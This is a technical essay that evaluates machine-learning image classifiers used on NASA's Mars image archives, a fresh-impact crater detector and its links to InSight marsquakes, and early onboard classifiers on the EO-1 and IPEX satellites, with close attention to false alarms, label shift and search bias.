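HiRISENet took about five days to process all 65,091 HiRISE images on a machine with a graphics processor. It assigned 29,608 landmarks to a class other than "other" with a confidence of at least 0.9. MSLNet processed 1,057,912 Curiosity images and classified 136,967 of them with a confidence of at least 0.9.

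Wagstaff and colleagues report 29,608 landmarks, 81 per cent more than in the first release, which implies that the first release had about 16,344. *Deep Mars* gives 16,344 as the number of images that contained landmarks, rather than of landmarks themselves. If that is right, the increase was smaller than 81 per cent, since one image can contain several landmarks.

The next table compares the published counts for the archive and the labelled images. For HiRISE, the middle column shows how many features people labelled, and the last column shows how many tags passed the threshold.

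| | Labelled images | Archive in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| HiRISE features per image | 8.7 | 0.45 |
| Craters as a share of HiRISE features | 39% | Nearly twice as high |
| Curiosity images with a confidence of at least 0.9 | 48% (test set) | 13% |

The developers discuss only the middle row. The share of Curiosity images with a tag that met the threshold fell from 48 to 13 per cent, which may have a harmless explanation. All the labelled images were of one fully processed type, and the three cameras had produced only 126,133 of those by sol 2,224. Most of the million images in the run were therefore probably other versions of the same pictures, which could lower the network's confidence, as could new terrain. An abstention rate can be measured without labels, and a rise like this one is a good reason to check a sample by hand.

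The gap for HiRISE is larger, at almost 20 to one. The threshold excludes some real features, but HiRISENet found more than half of the features in most classes of the test set, so the threshold cannot account for most of the gap. A better explanation is that the labelled images were unusually rich in features. A planetary scientist chose relevant HiRISE images for the first data set, and the second round of labelling targeted rare classes.

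Because these features are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms could make a large share of the tags wrong. Wagstaff, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Analysis of PDS Mars Images to Improve Discoverability*, seem to put the number of landmarks in the HiRISE archive at 15 million. If so, HiRISENet tagged about one landmark in 500. A false alarm on one landmark in 1,000 would then have produced 15,000 wrong tags, about half the total. Nothing suggests the real rate was that high, but the test-set accuracy of 96.7 per cent does not rule it out.

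### Finding faults without correct labels

The change in the share of craters was the clearest sign that the archive differed from the labelled set. Wagstaff and colleagues offer two explanations. The labelled images may not represent all of Mars, in which case the tags could all be correct. Or HiRISENet may be more confident about craters than about other features, so that more craters pass the threshold and searches for the other classes miss more than searches for craters do. HiRISENet may also have mistaken other things for craters, as it sometimes did with impact ejecta in the test. The share alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the paper reports no hand-checked sample that could. Wagstaff and colleagues call the crater tags highly reliable, but warn that small, faint, worn or distorted craters are less likely to be tagged.

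Spiders and Swiss cheese both form in the south polar region. Each landmark's latitude is known even though the image doesn't show it, so the developers deleted all predictions of either class from outside that region. This correction is sensible and takes little effort, because it needs no labels or retraining.

The rule cannot remove a false spider near the south pole, though, or restore a real one that the network missed, and missed spiders were the bigger problem in the test. It would also hide any real spider in an unexpected place, which is the kind of find a scientist might most want to see. The developers do not say how many predictions they deleted. If the rule is right, each deletion is a known error, so the total would give a rough idea of how often the network falsely detects spiders elsewhere.

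A related project at JPL fixed a regional fault by adding labels. *Large Mars Model* (Rebbapragada, Kerner and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of networks that map frost on Mars. After the team discovered that the networks performed poorly in the southern hemisphere, people labelled a second round of images. More labels can improve the network itself, whereas a latitude rule only filters its output. However, according to the slides, labelling takes several months for each data set, while HiRISENet needed five days for the whole archive.

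The developers also reviewed mistakes on the images that did have labels. Using a browser tool they built in 2019, they found the mislabelled craters and the drill-hole training pictures that all showed the same hole. Lu and colleagues found that HiRISENet also missed slope streaks that were very faint, very small or off-centre. They rechecked the slope-streak and crater labels, and looked for pictures of other drill holes from the sols in the training set. A review like this finds the causes of errors better than any archive-wide count, but only for the kinds of image that somebody has already labelled.

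For the longer term, Wagstaff and colleagues planned to try label shift adaptation, which estimates how common each class is in the new images and adjusts the network's probabilities to match. If craters are twice as common as in training, the probability of "crater" goes up for every image. The estimate comes from the network's own predictions, so the method assumes that each class still looks as it did in training. If HiRISENet was overcounting craters by mistaking other things for them, the adjustment could add to the errors. The team's later abstracts do not mention putting the method into use.

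### Why the classes changed

Curiosity's drive planners asked for the first set of classes, which were mostly rover parts and were easy to start with because labels for them already existed. "Wheel" mattered most because by 2017 the mission was increasingly aware that rough ground was damaging the wheels faster than expected. Engineers could already find pictures aimed at a wheel. Searching by content would also find pictures of rocks or soil that happened to include a wheel, giving engineers more images for tracking the damage. The 2019 presentation shows results of such a search from August 2012, when Curiosity landed, to January 2019.

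The first classifier's success led to requests for science classes, such as layered rock and light-toned veins, which help scientists work out the history of water on Mars. According to the 2019 abstract, the developers also created the new Curiosity data set because the error review had found faults in the old one. They trained a second network on the new classes and kept the old one as a second stage for rover parts, and MSLNet now covers 35 classes. This saved them from relabelling the old images, but the second stage depends on the first. If the new network mistakes a picture of the rover's scoop for "nearby surface", the old network never processes it.

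HiRISENet's classes changed for different reasons. The filter that crops landmarks from the images kept selecting their black borders, because a sharp black edge stands out. The first version therefore had an "edge" class, only so that the team could find and discard these patches. The 2020 version dropped this class and added three new ones to cover more of what users might look for. All three are rare, which is why the team did the extra round of labelling.

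In 2020 the Atlas still gave each landmark or Curiosity picture only one class. The developers later considered this a mistake. A crater can contain a slope streak, and a rover picture can show both hardware and the horizon. Even with a priority list, the volunteers sometimes found it hard to choose, which made the labels less consistent. For MERNet the team therefore allowed several classes per image, and took the classes partly from a survey of scientists, engineers and members of the public. It planned to do the same for the other two classifiers, but there is no published account of it doing so.

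In July 2026, the public Atlas search page listed only 14 of the 25 MERNet classes that Lu and colleagues had tested. Nine of the ten classes that had scored zero were missing, which suggests that somebody had removed classes that did not work. However, the tenth, "soil trench", was still listed, and "spherules" and "rover deck" were missing although the network had found some of them. The PDS Imaging Node does not explain the choice on the page. Leaving out a failed class is better than offering a search that finds nothing, since a user might take an empty result to mean that the rover never photographed what they searched for.

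The same page offered content searches for two missions beyond Mars, Cassini at Saturn and Galileo at Jupiter. It marked all its content searches "Beta". For Galileo's pictures of the moon Europa, a learned classifier labelled each pixel as ridge, plain, crater or another class, and people then reviewed the results. The page does not mention a similar review for any of the Mars classifiers, which cover much larger archives.

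Wagstaff and colleagues recommend working with scientists to make choosing classes easier. In 2019 the team was also adding a second tool to the Atlas, to help users find things that no class covers. It ranked images by how unusual they were. A neural network turned each image into a list of numbers, and a program built a compact summary of the images it had already processed. The images that this summary reproduced worst ranked highest. The 2021 paper does not say whether the team ever released the tool to the public.

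With each new version, users also need to know which network produced a given tag. In *Designing a Machine Learning Local Data Dictionary* (2021), Le and McAuley proposed that the PDS store models in a standard format, together with their settings, training images and predictions. The Mars classifiers were to be the first case. A user who found a bad tag could then trace it to a specific version and check whether the training images had included anything similar.

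### What the search records say about trust

The search records show that people wanted to search by content. In the first eight months of 2017, searches by class increased for both Curiosity and HiRISE images, with many more for Curiosity. *Deep Mars* suggests that Curiosity drew more searches because MSLNet had more classes, users were interested in rover parts, or the developers had presented the tool to the Curiosity science team. Searches of HiRISE images by class continued to grow over the next three years, and "crater" was the most popular class.

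Searches of Curiosity images were much more erratic. In early 2019, the number of queries for "wheel" rose by several orders of magnitude. The queries arrived so close together that Wagstaff and colleagues think a script probably sent them, and they suggest that someone may have been collecting images to train another classifier.

If so, nobody may have looked at the results, and any wrong tags would have become wrong labels in another team's data set. The burst also makes the totals a poor measure of how many people were interested in wheels.

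The 2021 paper describes the most quoted usage figure, 62,613, in two ways. The introduction gives it as the number of searches that the classifiers served from late 2016 to August 2020, but a later passage gives it as the number of visitors who made such searches from July 2017 to August 2020. The two quantities are unlikely to be identical, especially over different periods. "Visitors" seems more likely to be right, because that passage names the source, Google Analytics, and breaks the figure down by country, with about half of the visitors in the United States and the rest in some 180 countries. The total number of searches is therefore unknown. Google Analytics would probably also have missed any queries that a script sent straight to the index, because it normally counts visits to a web page.

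The developers also looked at the 20 internet domains that sent the most queries between January and July 2020:

| Origin | Share of these queries |
|---|---|
| Internet service providers | 40% |
| JPL | 33% |
| Unidentified | 23% |
| Remote Sensing Technology Center of Japan | 2% |
| University of Wyoming | 1% |
| SoftBank (Japan) | 1% |

A third of the queries came from JPL, which built the classifiers. Wagstaff and colleagues find this unsurprising because JPL runs many of the missions, but some of those queries could have come from people testing the system. Queries through an internet provider could have come from a geologist working from home or a schoolchild.

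None of these figures shows that users trusted the tags, because a user who glances at one page of craters counts as much as one who checks every result. Users' requests are somewhat better evidence. Some users asked to download the latitude and longitude of every landmark, probably to use the tags in their own work, and the team added a file with the coordinates. The rover planners and scientists who asked for particular classes also expected them to be useful. However, the paper does not describe any user checking a set of tags or reporting a wrong one. The developers knew they lacked this information and said they were looking for unobtrusive ways to find out why people used the classifications.

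### Whether the tags reached Atlas IV

The 2020 versions of HiRISENet and MSLNet are the latest that any published account describes as running in the Atlas. *Content-based Search of Large Image Archives at PDS Imaging Node*, a 2022 paper from the same team, describes a way of choosing which images to label next. The method picks a batch of images that together resemble the remaining unlabelled ones, with few that nearly duplicate each other or images already labelled. This could help with the mismatch between the labelled set and the archive. The abstract also mentions combining several networks and using prototypes, as Proto-MSLNet does to show its evidence, but does not report that any of this went into public use.

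A later version of the abstract, *Content-Based Search of Large Image Archives at the PDS Imaging Node* (Lu, Wagstaff and colleagues, 2023), is no clearer. It dates the first results for Curiosity, Spirit and Opportunity, Cassini and Galileo all to 2017. The date for Spirit and Opportunity conflicts with the 2021 MERNet paper, which presents MERNet as the first classifier for those rovers' Pancam images.

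In March 2024 Rebbapragada and colleagues called the available content searches a "static set" and proposed replacing them with a general model of Mars images. The model would learn from unlabelled pictures by filling in hidden parts. A scientist could then upload a small set of examples, such as gullies without frost, and adapt the model to find more. This would remove the need to guess in advance what users will want. It would also produce many small classifiers that no central team had tested, so each user would have to judge how reliable their own search was.

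The archive's search page has changed since then. The PDS Imaging Node released Atlas IV, a complete rewrite, on February 5, 2026, and version 4.3, with a faster and easier interface, on October 5. Neither announcement mentions the classifiers. The only known link between Atlas IV and the classifiers is an undated entry in NASA's software catalogue, *Planetary Data System Image Atlas IV*, which lists "machine learning-driven feature classification" among the program's features but does not name a classifier or a mission.

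The technical guides to Atlas IV, PDS Imaging Node's *Search* and *Archive*, contain sample records with no field for a class. But the samples come from the Perseverance mission, which HiRISENet, MSLNet and MERNet do not cover, and some are shortened. The missing field is therefore weak evidence about the records for Curiosity or HiRISE images.

No published source shows that the existing tags moved to Atlas IV, that anyone retrained the classifiers for it, or that Proto-MSLNet became part of it. In July 2026 the old Atlas still had its content filters, but it carried a notice that it was being updated and some data might be unavailable. In October the Imaging Node still linked to both the old Atlas and Atlas IV. It was shutting down JPL's servers and moving to the cloud, and it warned that some links might stop working.

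## Fresh craters found by a classifier and checked by a second camera

Nobody has published a systematic check of the tags in NASA's archive. JPL's search for new impact craters on Mars offers better evidence, because people reviewed the classifier's top candidates and a sharper camera then photographed the sites they accepted as discoveries.

In this work, a fresh impact is one that scientists can date because an earlier image of the site shows no mark and a later one does. Most of the craters are only a few metres wide. Each Context Camera pixel covers about 6 metres of ground, so the camera's images rarely show the crater itself. They do show the blast zone, where the impact has disturbed the dust and often left a dark patch that can be hundreds of metres across. By 2020, scientists had found more than 1,000 fresh impacts by comparing these images by eye and requesting closer views from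 HiRISE.

### Training on known impacts

Wagstaff and colleagues cut squares of 300 by 300 pixels, about 1.8 kilometres wide, from Context Camera images. Each of the 1,856 positive examples is centred on a fresh impact that HiRISE had already confirmed. People checked these examples and removed any that were taken before the impact or in which the mark had faded or lay outside the square. The 4,973 negative examples came from random places on Mars. The team did not use the existing databases of craters more than a kilometre wide, because those craters look nothing like the fresh impacts, which appear as a dark smudge around a crater too small to see.

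The network was Inception-V3, a 42-layer CNN already trained on ordinary photographs. The team fine-tuned it on 6,156 of the squares, plus five altered copies of each, and held out the other 673, chosen at random. On those 673 squares, its accuracy was 97.5 per cent, its precision 0.98 and its recall 0.93.

These scores are probably a little too high. In *Large-Scale Automated Detection of Fresh Impacts on Mars Using Machine Learning*, which describes an early trial of the system, Munje, Daubar and colleagues (2020) report that the positive examples came from only 623 sites, or about three images per site. The random split could therefore put pictures of the same impact in both sets. MSLNet's developers had largely avoided this problem by splitting by date. The team also calibrated the classifier on the held-out squares, which left no untouched images for a final test, but this matters less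 because the calibration adjusted only three numbers.

### Two billion windows

In 2020 the team ran the classifier on 112,207 Context Camera images taken between September 2006 and December 2019. A program moved a 300-pixel window across each image in steps of 75 pixels, and the network scored each position. Because the windows overlap, the same spot can appear in up to 16 of them. Scoring the roughly 2 billion windows took about a week on between 500 and 750 processor cores at JPL. According to JPL, this averaged five seconds per image, compared with about 40 minutes for a person.

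The program then ranked the windows by confidence. Starting from the top, it grouped each window with any others within 600 metres, whatever their date, to make one candidate. Two filters shortened the list:

- **Latitude.** The team kept only candidates within 60 degrees of the equator. Nearer the poles, frost and ice change the surface every year and quickly erase the marks, and there were few reliable training examples.
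- **An earlier image without the mark.** At least one earlier window at the same place had to score below 0.5. Otherwise nobody could tell when the impact had happened.

The 1,000 candidates with the highest confidence went to human reviewers.

### False alarms when the target is rare

More than a million candidates had a confidence of at least 0.99. People had found only about 1,000 fresh impacts in well over a decade of searching, so most of the million are almost certainly false positives. The main cause of these errors is label shift, meaning that fresh impacts are far rarer in the archive than in the test set.

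The published counts imply that the held-out set had 176 squares with an impact and 497 without. The scores are possible only if the classifier missed 13 impacts and raised four false alarms. Four out of 497 is a false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent. At that rate, 2 billion windows would produce about 16 million false alarms.

The table compares the test with the archive, supposing that one window in 10,000 shows a fresh impact.

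| | Held-out squares | Whole archive (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 673 | 2 billion |
| Windows with a fresh impact | 176 | 200,000 |
| Correct detections | 163 | 185,000 |
| False alarms | 4 | 16 million |
| Precision | 98% | about 1% |

The figure of one in 10,000 is a guess. If a thousand known impacts each appeared in three images, and in 16 windows per image, they would account for about one window in 40,000, and there must be other impacts that nobody has found or dated. A different guess would change the precision but hardly affect the number of false alarms.

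That number also assumes that the held-out negatives resemble the rest of the archive. This is reasonable because they came from random places, although the camera has photographed some places far more often than others. With only four false alarms to go on, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 per cent, which would mean between 4 million and 40 million false alarms. The estimate counts windows rather than places, so one dark hill could cause 16 false alarms in every image that shows it. It also includes every score above 0.5, so it is not directly comparable with the million candidates that scored 0.99 or more.

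In the early trial, Munje and colleagues ran the classifier on 455 images of known impact sites that they had kept out of training. They got 25,715 detections with a confidence of at least 0.85, or about 57 per image. The window moved half its width at a time, so one impact could appear in about four windows. Unless a typical image contained a dozen or more impacts, most of the detections were wrong. But an estimated 87 of the 100 highest-ranked detections showed real impacts.

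Calibration could not prevent this, because it matched the classifier's confidence to the held-out set, where 26 per cent of the squares show an impact. If the true share is different, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let *p* be the calibrated confidence, *π* the share of impacts in the held-out set and *π*′ their share in the archive. The corrected confidence *p*′ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

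With *π* = 0.26 and *π*′ = 0.0001, a confidence of 0.99 falls to about 0.03. This assumes, as label shift adaptation does, that each class looks the same as it did in training.

The correction lowers every score but doesn't change their order, so the team could review candidates from the top of the ranking without applying it. A fixed threshold, like the 0.9 used for archive tags, would have left reviewers with more than a million candidates.

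### What reviewers made of the top 1,000

For each candidate, reviewers opened a web page that showed every Context Camera image of the site by date, with a green outline around those that scored at least 0.95. The page also linked to any existing HiRISE images. Four people shared the work. They all began with the same 50 or so candidates and discussed their disagreements so that they would judge the rest consistently.

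Gao, Daubar and colleagues (2021) published a first count in *Using Machine Learning to Complement New Martian Crater Inventories*, which the team later revised.

| Reviewers' verdict | First count | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| Datable fresh impact, already known | 161 | 99 |
| Datable fresh impact, new | 76 | 70 |
| Looks fresh, but no image from before the impact | 461 | 465 |
| Old impact | 165 | 166 |
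| Not an impact | 89 | 89 |
| Duplicate of another candidate | 48 | 111 |

The number of duplicates rose by 63 and the number of known impacts fell by 62, so the reviewers had probably counted some known craters more than once. Small errors in the position of each image had prevented the program from grouping these candidates.

Excluding duplicates, there were 889 candidates, of which 634, or 71 per cent, looked like fresh impacts. That is well below the 98 per cent precision in the test, even though these candidates had the highest confidence scores. The 89 that were not impacts included shadows, dust-devil tracks and streaks left by wind or material sliding down a slope. Mistaking an old impact for a fresh one is a less serious error, since a meteorite did strike there.

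The 465 undatable candidates also point to some misses by the classifier. Each had passed the filter that required an earlier image without the mark, but the reviewers found no such image. The filter relied on the classifier's scores, so the classifier had apparently given a low score to an earlier image that already showed the mark, perhaps because the mark was faint or near the edge of the window. Gao and colleagues suggest that images from older Mars orbiters could date some of these impacts.

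### What HiRISE confirmed

The team requested HiRISE images of the 70 new sites through HiWish, a website where anyone can suggest a target. HiRISE's pixels cover 25 centimetres of ground, so its images can show the craters themselves. The first confirmed discovery was a cluster of craters, each about 4 metres wide, in the Noctis Fossae region. The cluster formed between March 2010 and May 2012, and HiRISE photographed it on August 26, 2020.

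HiRISE confirmed 69 of the 70 sites. At the other, dark blotches had appeared by May 2017 and were still there in February 2018, but were gone by April 2019. When HiRISE photographed the site in August 2020, there was no crater. Wagstaff and colleagues suspect that wind had moved bright dust around. On the Context Camera images alone, the site would have entered the catalogue as an impact.

The success rate of 69 out of 70 measures the classifier and the reviewers together, since the reviewers had already removed the candidates they found unconvincing. It also checks only for false positives. The team did not request HiRISE images of the rejected candidates, so a real impact that a reviewer mistook for a shadow could have stayed rejected. Some rejected sites may, however, have been among the 228 candidates that already had a HiRISE image.

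Electronics for one of the detectors in the second camera, HiRISE, began to fail in August 2023, and the HiRISE team warns in its image catalogue of a gap down the middle of newer images. The camera was still monitoring new impact sites in November 2026.

People searching by eye independently found three of the 69 impacts during the study. Compared with the full catalogue, the other 66 were smaller, with an average diameter of 5.0 metres rather than 7.2, and more of them were clusters (73 per cent rather than 59). Clusters form when a meteoroid breaks up in the atmosphere, and their marks are less regular. Wagstaff and colleagues suggest that the classifier may be better than people at finding small impacts. However, people had already found many of the larger ones, so the remaining impacts would tend to be small whoever searched for them.

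The size difference is relevant to a disagreement over why Mars appears to have relatively fewer small new craters than the Moon. Wagstaff and colleagues think that missed small impacts could be part of the reason. *New craters on Mars* (2022), an updated catalogue of the known impacts, accepts that the record is biased but concludes that the biases are not large enough to explain the difference. Sixty-six additions to a catalogue of more than 1,000 impacts are too few to settle the disagreement.

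### A bias towards dusty ground

Thermal inertia measures how well ground stores heat, and is low for dust and high for rock. Known fresh impacts are most common where thermal inertia is about 150 units, while the most common value across Mars is about 225. There is no reason for meteoroids to strike dusty ground more often, so the difference must come from the search. Impacts that disturb the bright Martian dust leave dark marks that are easy to see. On rocky ground the mark may be smaller, or bright against a dark background.

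If scientists miss impacts on rocky ground, they underestimate how often craters form. They use that rate to work out how long a surface has been collecting craters, so they may think surfaces on Mars are older than they are.

Wagstaff and colleagues had hoped that a classifier trained on impacts from both kinds of ground would search more evenly. To measure the bias, they divided thermal inertia into ten bins and compared the share of detected impacts in each bin, *O*ᵢ, with the share expected if impacts fell evenly across the planet, *E*ᵢ. The measure is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

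$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(O\,\|\,E)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}O_i\log\frac{O_i}{E_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a planet is half dusty and half rocky, and 80 per cent of its known impacts are on dusty ground. The divergence is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the dusty share of impacts rises to 90 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37.

The divergence was 0.337 for the impacts people had found and 0.528 for the classifier's most confident detections, so the classifier had made the bias worse. Its training examples came mostly from dusty ground, and it was most confident about impacts that looked like them. The team then selected those impacts by reviewing only the top of the ranking.

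The team therefore tried a stratified review, taking the 100 most confident candidates from each of ten thermal-inertia bins. An impact on rocky ground could then reach a reviewer even if thousands of clearer ones on dust ranked higher. This reduced the divergence to 0.316 and produced five additional likely impacts, which HiRISE had not yet imaged when the paper came out. Wagstaff and colleagues report four discoveries on ground with a thermal inertia of at least 400 units, whereas the highest value among the 69 earlier discoveries was 394.

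The improvement over the human searches, from 0.337 to 0.316, is small. The divergence gives most weight to the dusty bins, where most impacts are, so a few finds on rock barely change it. The figure also depends partly on how the team drew the sample. Reviewing 100 candidates from every bin gives rocky ground far more weight than its share of the planet, which raises the rocky share of the detections even if the classifier misses most of the impacts there. JPL's 2021 project poster *Assessment of Machine-Discovered Fresh Impacts on Mars* reports significantly higher detection rates on dustier ground for both people and the classifier, though the effect is slightly weaker for the classifier.

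A stratified review also cannot help find impacts that score low everywhere because of their appearance. Only 4 per cent of the impacts in the full catalogue have light-toned marks, and none of the 66 machine-only finds do. Wagstaff and colleagues conclude that reducing this bias would require retraining with more examples of such impacts.

### How many impacts are still missing

The recall of 0.93 is the share of known impacts that the classifier recognised in the test. To measure recall over the whole planet, scientists would need to know of every impact, including those that neither people nor the classifier had found. They could estimate it by exhaustively searching a random sample of images, but fresh impacts are so rare that the sample would have to be very large, and people would still overlook the faintest marks.

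Comparing the two searches probably gives too high an estimate of the share of datable impacts that people find. People already knew about 99 of the 169 datable impacts in the top 1,000, or 59 per cent, which would be an estimate of that share if the two searches had been independent. But the classifier had learned from the human catalogue, so it was likely to rank known impacts highly, and both searches tended to miss the same impacts on rocky ground.

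A seismometer gives a more independent count because it can record an impact whatever the colour of the ground. NASA's InSight lander operated one on Mars until 2022 and recorded more than 1,300 marsquakes. *Seismically detected cratering on Mars* (2024) found impact rates between two and ten times higher than those from orbital images, depending on crater size, but it had only a few seismically detected impacts to study. Ingrid Daubar, who led the research, also worked on the classifier.

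### Matching craters with marsquakes

Seismologists can use a crater's known position to determine exactly where the waves from an impact began. By early 2024 they had matched eight impacts with InSight's records. Valentin Bickel of the University of Bern, who had helped review the original candidates, led a new search for craters that formed during the mission within about 3,000 kilometres of the lander.

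In *GOTCHA! Machine Learning-assisted Mapping & Correlation of Co-InSight Impacts on Mars*, Bickel, Daubar and colleagues (2024) used the same approach with a better way of comparing images from different dates. They cut the images into tiles on a fixed grid, so that each tile showed the same piece of ground every time. The program flagged a tile when the classifier's answer changed from "non-impact" to "impact", so a dark hill that always resembled an impact was never flagged. A person then reviewed every flagged tile, rather than only the highest-ranked ones, and requested HiRISE images of the likely impacts.

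At that point the team had 55 impacts. *New Impacts around the InSight Lander* (Bickel, Daubar and colleagues, 2024) reports a final count of 123, all photographed by HiRISE, and finds that 49 seismic events could match one or more of the craters. JPL's *NASA's InSight Finds Marsquakes From Meteoroids Go Deeper Than Expected* (2025) describes the 49 as craters, but University of Bern's *AI unveils* (2025) also describes them as seismic events. These are only possible matches, because the images before and after an impact limit its date to a range, and a wider range is more likely to include an unrelated quake.

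Charalambous, Pike and colleagues (2024), in *New Impacts on Mars*, linked a quake called S0794a to a crater 21.5 metres wide in Cerberus Fossae, 1,640 kilometres from InSight. All earlier matches had been within 300 kilometres of the lander or more than 3,500 kilometres away. Many quakes start underground in Cerberus Fossae, so seismologists could for the first time compare those with an impact in the same region. They concluded that the waves had travelled through the mantle, below the crust, where they move faster. Many other quakes may therefore have been up to twice as far from InSight as seismologists had thought. Both teams' journal papers came out in February 2025.

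The Cerberus Fossae crater was one of the largest new ones in the search area, yet every search by eye had missed it. This suggests that the classifier adds more than small impacts that people find hard to see. Still, Bickel told JPL that the tool was "not quite as good as a human", although much faster. A person studying one image carefully may outperform the classifier, but nobody has time to study tens of thousands of images that carefully.

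Some dating work also relied on other cameras. A researcher quoted by EarthSky (2025) said the team had identified an impact in a single pixel from a low-resolution camera that monitors Martian weather daily.

The 123 craters also raised the estimated impact rate. For craters more than 3.9 metres wide, Bickel and colleagues calculated 2.7 impacts per million square kilometres per year, or about 390 a year over the whole planet. Astronomy's *Probe counts space rock impacts on Mars* (2013) reported an earlier estimate of just over 200 a year. The new rate is 1.65 to 2.5 times higher than previous estimates from orbital images, but about five times lower than one based on seismic data. Imperial College London's *Surprising meteorite impact rate on Mars can act as 'cosmic clock'* (2024) gives a seismic estimate of 280 to 360 impacts a year for craters more than 8 metres wide, which are much rarer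 than those more than 3.9 metres wide.

The classifier's recall on the whole planet remains unknown. The factor of five suggests that the classifier and its reviewers find about one impact in five, but some of the missing impacts may have left no mark visible to the Context Camera. The seismic rate is also uncertain, and the Cerberus Fossae result makes it more so. If the quakes were farther away than seismologists had assumed, the same number of impacts was spread over a larger area, which would lower the rate. Each impact would also have been stronger than they had thought, which would change the estimated crater sizes.

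No retrained version of the classifier seems to have appeared since 2022. The training images have been public since *Mars orbital images of fresh impacts from CTX* (2021), so another group could add impacts on rocky ground or with light-toned marks. In the long term, JPL aims to run similar classifiers on board future Mars orbiters so that the orbiters can send the most interesting images first. Fresh impacts would be just as rare in those images, and no reviewer could remove the false alarms before they affected which images the orbiter sent first.

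## Learned classifiers on board spacecraft in Earth orbit

No learned image classifier is known to have run on a spacecraft at another planet. JPL developed software for the Mars Odyssey orbiter to detect hot spots and track the edge of the polar caps on board, but never flew it. AEGIS runs on Mars rovers but is not a learned classifier. The Moon seems to be the farthest a learned classifier has travelled. A CNN called MoonNet flew on the commercial lander HAKUTO-R, which launched in December 2022, according to *Deploying artificial intelligence capabilities by hybridizing a neural network on a satellite* (2023). The lander reached lunar orbit but crashed in April 2023 while trying to land.

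Learned classifiers are much easier to test in Earth orbit than on planetary missions. Launches and satellites have become cheap enough for operators to accept more risk (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft*, 2025). Small satellites can also carry commercial processors. One of these, the Myriad X, flies on several newer satellites and does about a trillion calculations a second on one watt of power, while EO-1's processor ran 8 million instructions a second. Engineers also have far more labelled images of Earth than of any other planet, many of them from Sentinel-2, a group of European satellites whose images are free to use.

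### Earth Observing-1

EO-1, launched in November 2000, has the longest record. From late 2003 it ran the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, JPL software that analysed images on board and could order a follow-up observation within hours. The software looked for events such as lakes freezing or thawing and sea ice breaking up. The images came from a hyperspectral camera with about 200 usable narrow colour bands, but the software could read only 12 of them on board. The processor was also too slow to apply all the corrections that images get on the ground.

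The learned classifier that ran on EO-1 alongside the hand-written one was a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM treats the band values of a pixel as coordinates, so that every pixel is a point in space, and looks for a flat boundary between the pixels of one class and all the others. Many boundaries may do the job. The SVM picks the one with the widest gap between it and the nearest examples on either side, which makes mistakes on new pixels less likely. With 11 bands *x*₁ to *x*₁₁, the score for class *k* is

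$$s_k=b_k+\sum_{i=1}^{11}w_{k,i}\,x_i$$

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and five classes need only 60 of these numbers. Other SVMs can draw curved boundaries, but they may have to compare each new pixel with thousands of stored examples, which would have taken EO-1 far too long.

An expert labelled 100 images, half for training and half for testing. Castano and colleagues report the following results on the test images, which contained more than 91 million pixels.

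| Class | Share of test pixels | Hand-written: precision | Hand-written: recall | SVM: precision | SVM: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 59% | 94% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Cloud | 17% | 77% | 55% | 83% | 66% |
| Snow | 14% | 71% | 84% | 79% | 77% |
| Water | 8% | 81% | 91% | 64% | 66% |
| Ice | 2% | 53% | 50% | 40% | 48% |

The hand-written classifier got 82.9 per cent of all pixels right and the support vector machine (SVM) 81.3 per cent. Castano and colleagues call the SVM slightly better, which is true only if the pixels it left unclassified count as water. The SVM needs a valid value in every band, and pixels of dark water often lack one. Counting the unclassified pixels as water raises the SVM's accuracy to 83.8 per cent, against 83.0 for the hand-written classifier, and implies that its recall for water rises from 66 to about 97 per cent. The main advantage of the learned classifiers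 was that they needed about a tenth as much of the expert's time as the hand-written one.

The test counted some correct classifications as errors. In one scene, the classifiers detected small lakes that the expert had not labelled.

Six in ten of the SVM's ice detections were wrong, which sounds fatal for a program that watches sea ice. The software could not compare a scene pixel by pixel with an earlier one either, because a timing uncertainty of one second shifted the image by about 7 kilometres. It therefore used only the totals for each class, and reported that sea ice was breaking up if

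$$\frac{\text{cloud}+\text{unclassified}}{\text{all pixels}}<0.60\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\text{snow}+\text{ice}}{\text{snow}+\text{ice}+\text{water}}<0.86$$

The first condition rejects scenes with too little visible ground. The second adds snow and ice together, so confusing them doesn't affect the result. A fully frozen scene causes a false alarm only if the classifier mistakes more than 14 per cent of it for water. But the rule doesn't take into account what the place looked like before, so it makes sense only where people know the sea was frozen.

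The SVM processed its first image on board on September 22, 2004, and correctly classified it as cloudy. On December 1 it detected open water near South Georgia, an island in the far South Atlantic, and EO-1 photographed the area again two days later. This was the first time the SVM had changed what the satellite did, about a year after the surrounding software began running. By 2006 it was in regular use.

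JPL later developed another SVM for EO-1, to find sulphur at glacial springs in Arctic Canada as practice for seeking signs of life on Jupiter's moon Europa. The first version had only 18 positive examples, all from one scene. The team then labelled 235 from seven scenes and found that it was best to treat sulphur on ice and sulphur on rock as separate groups, a distinction they could easily have missed with only one scene.

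### IPEX and four pictures from a balloon

IPEX was a 10-centimetre cube, built as a CubeSat, a type of small satellite with a standard size. It flew from December 2013 to January 2015, according to *Onboard Autonomy on the Intelligent Payload Experiment CubeSat Mission*. It ran TextureCam, the texture classifier that JPL had hoped to upload to Curiosity.

TextureCam is a random forest, a group of decision trees whose outputs are combined. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ratio between the values of two nearby pixels exceeds a threshold, and ends in a probability for each class. On IPEX, 16 trees sorted pixels into clear surface, cloud, haze at the planet's edge and outer space. To save time, the program classified only every tenth pixel in each direction and filled in the rest, which took less than a minute per image.

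JPL trained IPEX's random forest classifier on four hand-labelled images from a high-altitude balloon because it had no orbital images from the spacecraft's cameras before launch. *Onboard Autonomy on the Intelligent Payload EXperiment (IPEX) Cubesat Mission* (Chien, Doubleday and colleagues, 2014) reports an accuracy above 95 per cent for the two orbital images it shows. The classifier failed over dark terrain and in images with strong sun glare, as the team had expected.

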